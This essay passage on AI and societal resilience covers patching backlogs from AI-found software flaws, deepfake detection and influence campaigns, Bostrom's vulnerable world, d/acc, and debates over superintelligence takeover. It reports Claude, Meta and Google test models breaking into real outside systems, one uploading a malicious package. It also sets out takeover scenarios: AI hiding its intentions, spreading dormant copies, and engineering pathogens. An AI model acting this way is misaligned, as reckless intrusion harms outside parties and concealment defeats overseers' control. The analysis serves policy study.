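Much of the work falls on the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Many of the reports are recent, and some will prove to be false alarms, so the eventual share should be higher. But it would have to roughly quadruple to reach even the half assumed in the table.

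Critics think the project has achieved less than Anthropic suggests. The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, including 15 since early September, in its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The higher count seems the better measure of progress. It stood at 421 in early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Maintainers therefore patched about 200 flaws in the two months in which Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 candidates, so the backlog is growing quickly by either count.

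The quality of the reports also matters, because maintainers have to check each one. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. In late October curl stopped taking low- and medium-severity reports in private because it was getting so many from all sources.

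Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. But somebody else's AI may find a flaw while it waits in a queue, and from January 2027 Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90 (*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). Maintainers who are making progress can get two more weeks. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers have similar tools, but it will do harm if maintainers can't keep up. Funding maintainers would probably help more than either deadline. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

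A published patch protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches. The organisations surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identified as already in use by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI didn't cause the decline, but a large increase in new patches is unlikely to reverse it. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time.

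Attackers often move faster than that. About 29% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The share fell to about 23% in the first half of 2026 (*Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*, from ThreatCluster). For those flaws, even an instant response to publication would have been too late for some victims.

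So far, though, AI doesn't seem to have set off a wave of attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said that frontier models currently seem more likely to help defenders than attackers. This evidence is limited because it mostly covers flaws that somebody reported, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep quiet about it.

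### Who is left behind

Average patching times don't show how many organisations patch late or never. The WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a patch, and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. Hospitals and factories often run machines for decades. The manufacturer may no longer issue updates, or the owner may be unable to switch the machine off to install one. Finding more vulnerabilities can make these owners less safe, because attackers can use each published fix to learn where unpatched machines are weak.

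For such equipment, the useful measures are ones that work without a patch, such as offline backups and keeping old machines off the internet. Anthropic began a programme with 11 firms to protect industrial equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Britain may strengthen a bill that covers hospitals and utilities. Britain's AI minister nevertheless called it "likely, if not inevitable" that the country will suffer a major attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach, in which AI agents got into government health systems (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

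The head start may also be running out. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months in hacking skills, as the October estimate for Epoch AI suggests, they should have roughly matched the April version of Mythos by about November. By then, maintainers had patched an eighth of the flaws reported to them. The lead may also have been smaller from the start. The British pilot found that many models somewhat behind the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones when used with well-designed tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

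Six months of early access is plenty of time for an organisation that installs patches within 43 days, provided that a patch exists, but it does little for one that never installs them. Early access therefore mostly protects organisations that were already fairly well defended. A hospital with 15-year-old scanners needs money and staff more than it needs a better model.

### Synthetic media: a new test for every file

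Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI. The supply of possible fakes is unlimited, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's reason for long-run optimism doesn't apply. Defenders have three main technical tools, and each has a serious weakness.

A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to a file, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner tested how well image watermarks survive deliberate removal. Even for the most robust scheme they tested, the detection rate fell to 43%. People who run an open-weight generator can often switch the watermark off.

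Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was edited. It is most useful for showing that a genuine photograph is genuine. Its absence proves little, because most real files have none and websites often discard or ignore it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

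Detection software looks for traces that generators leave, so it can work on files with no watermark or provenance data. But it tends to do badly on fakes unlike those it was trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

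Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of files are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and synthetic ones. Out of 10,000 files, it flags 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 16% of the flagged files are synthetic. If 20% of the files were synthetic, about 83% of the flags would be correct. Detectors are therefore much more useful for checking a file that someone already has reason to doubt than for scanning everything on a platform.

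Platforms don't reliably label AI content even when they have promised to. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer new AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it, with some exceptions. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The law should make labels more common on ordinary content, but fraudsters won't comply with it.

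Some defences work even when nobody spots the fake. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. A rule requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, and such a rule will keep working however realistic the fakes become.

### Would labels have stopped the influence campaigns?

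On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. The centre's local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Governments felt they had to deny some of the resulting claims. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice.

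Reliable labels would probably have stopped only part of this. A label on a forged document might have made reporters suspicious, if it survived copying into a new file. But the research centre had real employees, and the main deception in the Iranian articles was about who wrote them. Plenty of honest writers use AI, so an editor couldn't have concluded from an "AI-generated" label that the journalist didn't exist. A video call or a check of previous employers might have revealed that. OpenAI could act because the operators used its service rather than an open-weight model.

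Teaching people to spot fakes by eye is unlikely to work well. In a 2024 review of 56 studies, Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people's average accuracy was about 56%, when guessing would give 50%, and generators have improved since. Teaching broader media literacy, such as checking who published a claim, is more promising, but it can make people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found this effect when they tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

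General distrust helps anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video became easy to make, so real video may be easier to dismiss now. Provenance data could help, since a recording is harder to dismiss if the camera signed it when it was made. But journalists and witnesses would need such cameras before the event, and most people's phones still don't sign what they record.

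## Irreversible harm and AI as the adversary

DNA screening, software patching and fraud checks can improve with practice, because people see what failed and fix it. That process breaks down if nobody recovers from the first failure, or if the opponent is an AI system that can study the defences and plan around them. It could also break down slowly if the institutions that run the defences stop needing the people they protect.

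### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

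His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

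- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's illustration | What he thinks would help most |
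| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | The nuclear power that strikes first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people benefit from small harms that add up | Emissions warm the planet by 15 to 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
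| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk of accidental devastation | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

Type 1 is closest to the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people tried to cause a disaster, three independent layers of defence that each fail 10% of the time would stop 99.9% of them, and about eight would succeed. Civilisation could probably survive if each success destroyed a city, but even one success would be too many if it released a pathogen that killed billions. How reliable the defences must be therefore depends on how much damage a single attacker can do.

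Bostrom finds milder remedies too weak in general. Halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because mass destruction with a new technology could take anywhere from one attacker to many thousands. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for something as common as glass. He supports targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But he thinks a general solution would require states that can intercept anyone who starts preparing mass destruction, and a global authority that can make every state cooperate.

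His most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. It would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead, so the system would have to exist beforehand.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't claim that the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers, which include helping despots stay in power. His framework leaves room for defence, since a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. He and supporters of resilience disagree about how often and how soon that will be possible.

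### Building defences without concentrating power

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather rely on defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he named this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air, without giving central authorities more power. Buterin argues that free societies also benefit when defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government.

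He objects to centralised control because the centre may itself be the source of the danger. *d/acc* (2025) criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that COVID is airborne. A global authority with near-total surveillance could make much worse mistakes, and few people would be free to challenge them.

That is a good reason to fear Bostrom's remedy, but it doesn't show that defence will always be possible. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones, but he doubts that this is enough when destruction keeps its advantage after both mature. Buterin himself accepts that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain. It works well against airborne disease but poorly against a bomb that anyone could make at home.

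In 2023 Buterin conceded that d/acc did not yet address superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The criticism he found most compelling was that good defences might take decades, while superintelligence might be only about six years away. His 2025 essay therefore adds two fallbacks.

One option is legal liability for users of AI, the companies that deploy it and the developers that build it. Buterin would also consider making people liable for equipment they own or operate if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners and operators a reason to secure their equipment, although it would burden hospitals that can't patch their old machines.

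The stronger fallback is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The signatures would apply to all chips at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

Buterin describes both measures as "only temporary stopgaps", because he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. The pause is also a partial concession to Bostrom, because three bodies that can each shut down most of the world's AI hardware would be a strong form of global governance, though far less intrusive than monitoring every person. Governments and chipmakers would have to agree to it before the emergency, which is the timing problem Bostrom describes.

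### An opponent that plans around every layer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, think no such defences would hold. The argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) doesn't depend on a particular method of attack. Someone playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even though they can't predict how.

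Yudkowsky sketched one possible attack in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. The AI emails DNA sequences to a synthesis company, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. He meant this as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so better DNA screening wouldn't change his conclusion.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching early versions fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal how an AI behaves once it can take over, and if it does, nobody can correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares are also sceptical of stacking protections, because minds weaker than the AI design every layer and may all miss the same flaws. If they are right, the AI's superior ability can make the layers fail together, so adding similar ones barely helps.

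This conclusion depends on several premises:

- Developers can't reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and the goals it acquires conflict with human survival.
- The system becomes far more capable than everyone else, including people with other AI systems, before defences catch up.
- Superior intelligence is enough to overcome practical limits, such as the need for equipment, materials and time.
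- The system can hide its intentions until its first serious attempt is likely to succeed.

The second and fourth premises matter most for resilience. An AI that has strong rivals, or that has to act early, may fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. If all four premises are true, resilience can do very little, and prevention is almost all that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

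### Whether defenders would have comparable AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes the second premise. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most people with engineered pathogens, then activates the pathogens with a chemical spray in mid-2030. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that if technology advances that quickly, defences should improve dramatically too.

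He suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). That is about enough to stop measles, since each case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population with no immunity. But the estimate assumes very wide adoption. If cleaner air covered only half of the places where people infect one another, it would reduce spread by a factor of 1.6 instead of four. The combined factor would then be about seven, and measles would keep spreading.

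Buterin expects that developers with good enough AI tools will eventually find the important security flaws in their code before they release it. Open-source maintainers are still far from that, and have patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. To protect people against manipulation, Buterin wants them to have loyal AI advisers running on their own devices.

Buterin says these defences have three preconditions. Local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack all of them at once, and it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, so the defences don't have to guarantee a human victory.

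In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objected that nobody in the scenario's worse ending has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal advisers wouldn't be loyal either. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that AI systems would be developing the defences. If the best systems were all allied against humans, they could fail to produce the crucial defences, or produce poor versions.

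Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI takeover, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's staff could compare its AI's ideas for defences with those of human experts, and become suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would agree enough to act on their suspicions. Davidson also argued that a six-month lead might not be decisive, since both taking over and installing physical defences could take years.

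Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the period of fastest progress and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed ones. That is about three months, but it does not show whether the model is trustworthy, and three months would be a much larger gap in capability if progress sped up.

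Yudkowsky joined the discussion without reading Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI should stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. One example can't settle the matter, but it illustrates how a feasible defence can arrive late because nobody had enough reason to build it.

The dispute mostly depends on whether defenders will have capable AI they can trust. Many of the best defences against a hostile AI would depend on work to make AI systems trustworthy, so resilience can't replace that work.

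Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the main defences against misuse outside the model, doubt that a superintelligence would escape control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning how much people let it affect the world. They expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems prove reliable in less important ones. They also think familiar precautions, such as limited permissions and monitoring, can keep people in control. But a deceptive AI could behave well to earn trust, and competition may push companies to trust it too soon.

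### Test models that broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

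Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

In the Claude cases, the isolation of the test, the model's training and the target's security all failed in the same incident. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on ordinary precautions such as isolating a test from the internet. It also strengthens the case for outside defences, because organisations can't count on developers to keep their models contained.

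The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. These models weren't trying to escape human control, and Anthropic could investigate and publish what had happened, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prevent that kind of learning. A more careful and capable intruder would presumably do better against the same defences, but the incidents don't show whether stronger defences would stop it. Any break-in that a model successfully hid would also be missing from the count.

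### Planning for loss of control

Governments are only starting to prepare for worse incidents. Britain, for example, is planning for ones involving AI agents. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this work because they assumed nobody could manage such incidents, and cites Yudkowsky and Soares for the assumption. He divides cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer into those where people could regain control at enormous cost and those where they could not. Response plans can help only in the first kind of case, so he wants to use resilience to make control recoverable in more cases.

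For example, robots could shut down unless they regularly received cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure. Power stations could have physical off switches that no cyberattack can bypass. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around, so humans wouldn't have to outsmart it.

In serious cases, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against people. If AI systems aren't adversarial but interact too fast for humans to supervise, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If an AI is adversarial, responders need to escalate deliberately, from isolating one system to shutting down data centres, networks and finally power supplies. They also have to remove the threat before they restore service, because the AI may have hidden dormant copies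 of itself on ordinary people's devices.

Shutting down power could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so leaders may hesitate until it is too late. Gruetzemacher wants backup food supplies and more robust electricity systems. These would make a shutdown less harmful, and so make the threat to carry it out more credible. Buterin's computing pause would need similar preparation if essential services came to depend on AI.

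The framework is entirely conceptual and does not cover how to detect or confirm a loss of control, which may be the hardest steps if the AI is deceptive. Its examples also assume that systems secure today could withstand a superintelligence, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Still, circuit breakers and food reserves are worth having even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, because less capable systems could also get out of control.

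### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a threat that doesn't require any AI system to attack or plot against people. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces human labour.

Companies pay people because they need workers, and produce what those people want to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income and ordinary consumers have less influence over what companies produce. A company that keeps employing people out of goodwill may lose out to competitors that don't.

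Culture has so far spread through human minds, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems can create and spread ideas much faster than people can, and they are increasingly part of the audience. Ideas could then spread without being good for people, especially if many people prefer AI companions to other people.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue, administration and security from AI has less reason to listen to them. Governments funded largely by oil already tend to bargain less with their citizens.

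People normally use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for rules that restrain companies. If their influence over all three declines together, they have few ways to correct any of them. Resilience would suffer because public health, DNA regulation and secure infrastructure all depend on institutions that act in people's interests. Workers may also lose the skills they would need to take over when an AI system fails. Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture" and classes it as accidental loss of control, but an automatic circuit breaker would do little to stop a change that takes years.

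States already support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, but pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire too. Norway is a more encouraging case, because it was a stable democracy before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive a large source of income that doesn't depend on most citizens' work, although Norway still needs workers and a fully automated economy would not.

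In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine accept much of the problem and propose a solution. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread control of AI widely before human labour loses its value. They also support defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, partly because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise power. Their concern about centralised power also leads them to reject Bostrom's Panopticon. They think resilience both depends on democracy and helps to protect it.

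The plan needs time, and there may be less of it than Drago and Laine expected. They cited a trend from the evaluator METR under which AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in almost seven years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months. 50% reliability is an easier standard than 80%, and most of METR's tasks involve software, so employers won't be able to replace most workers by then. But political reform and wider ownership usually take much longer than ten months.
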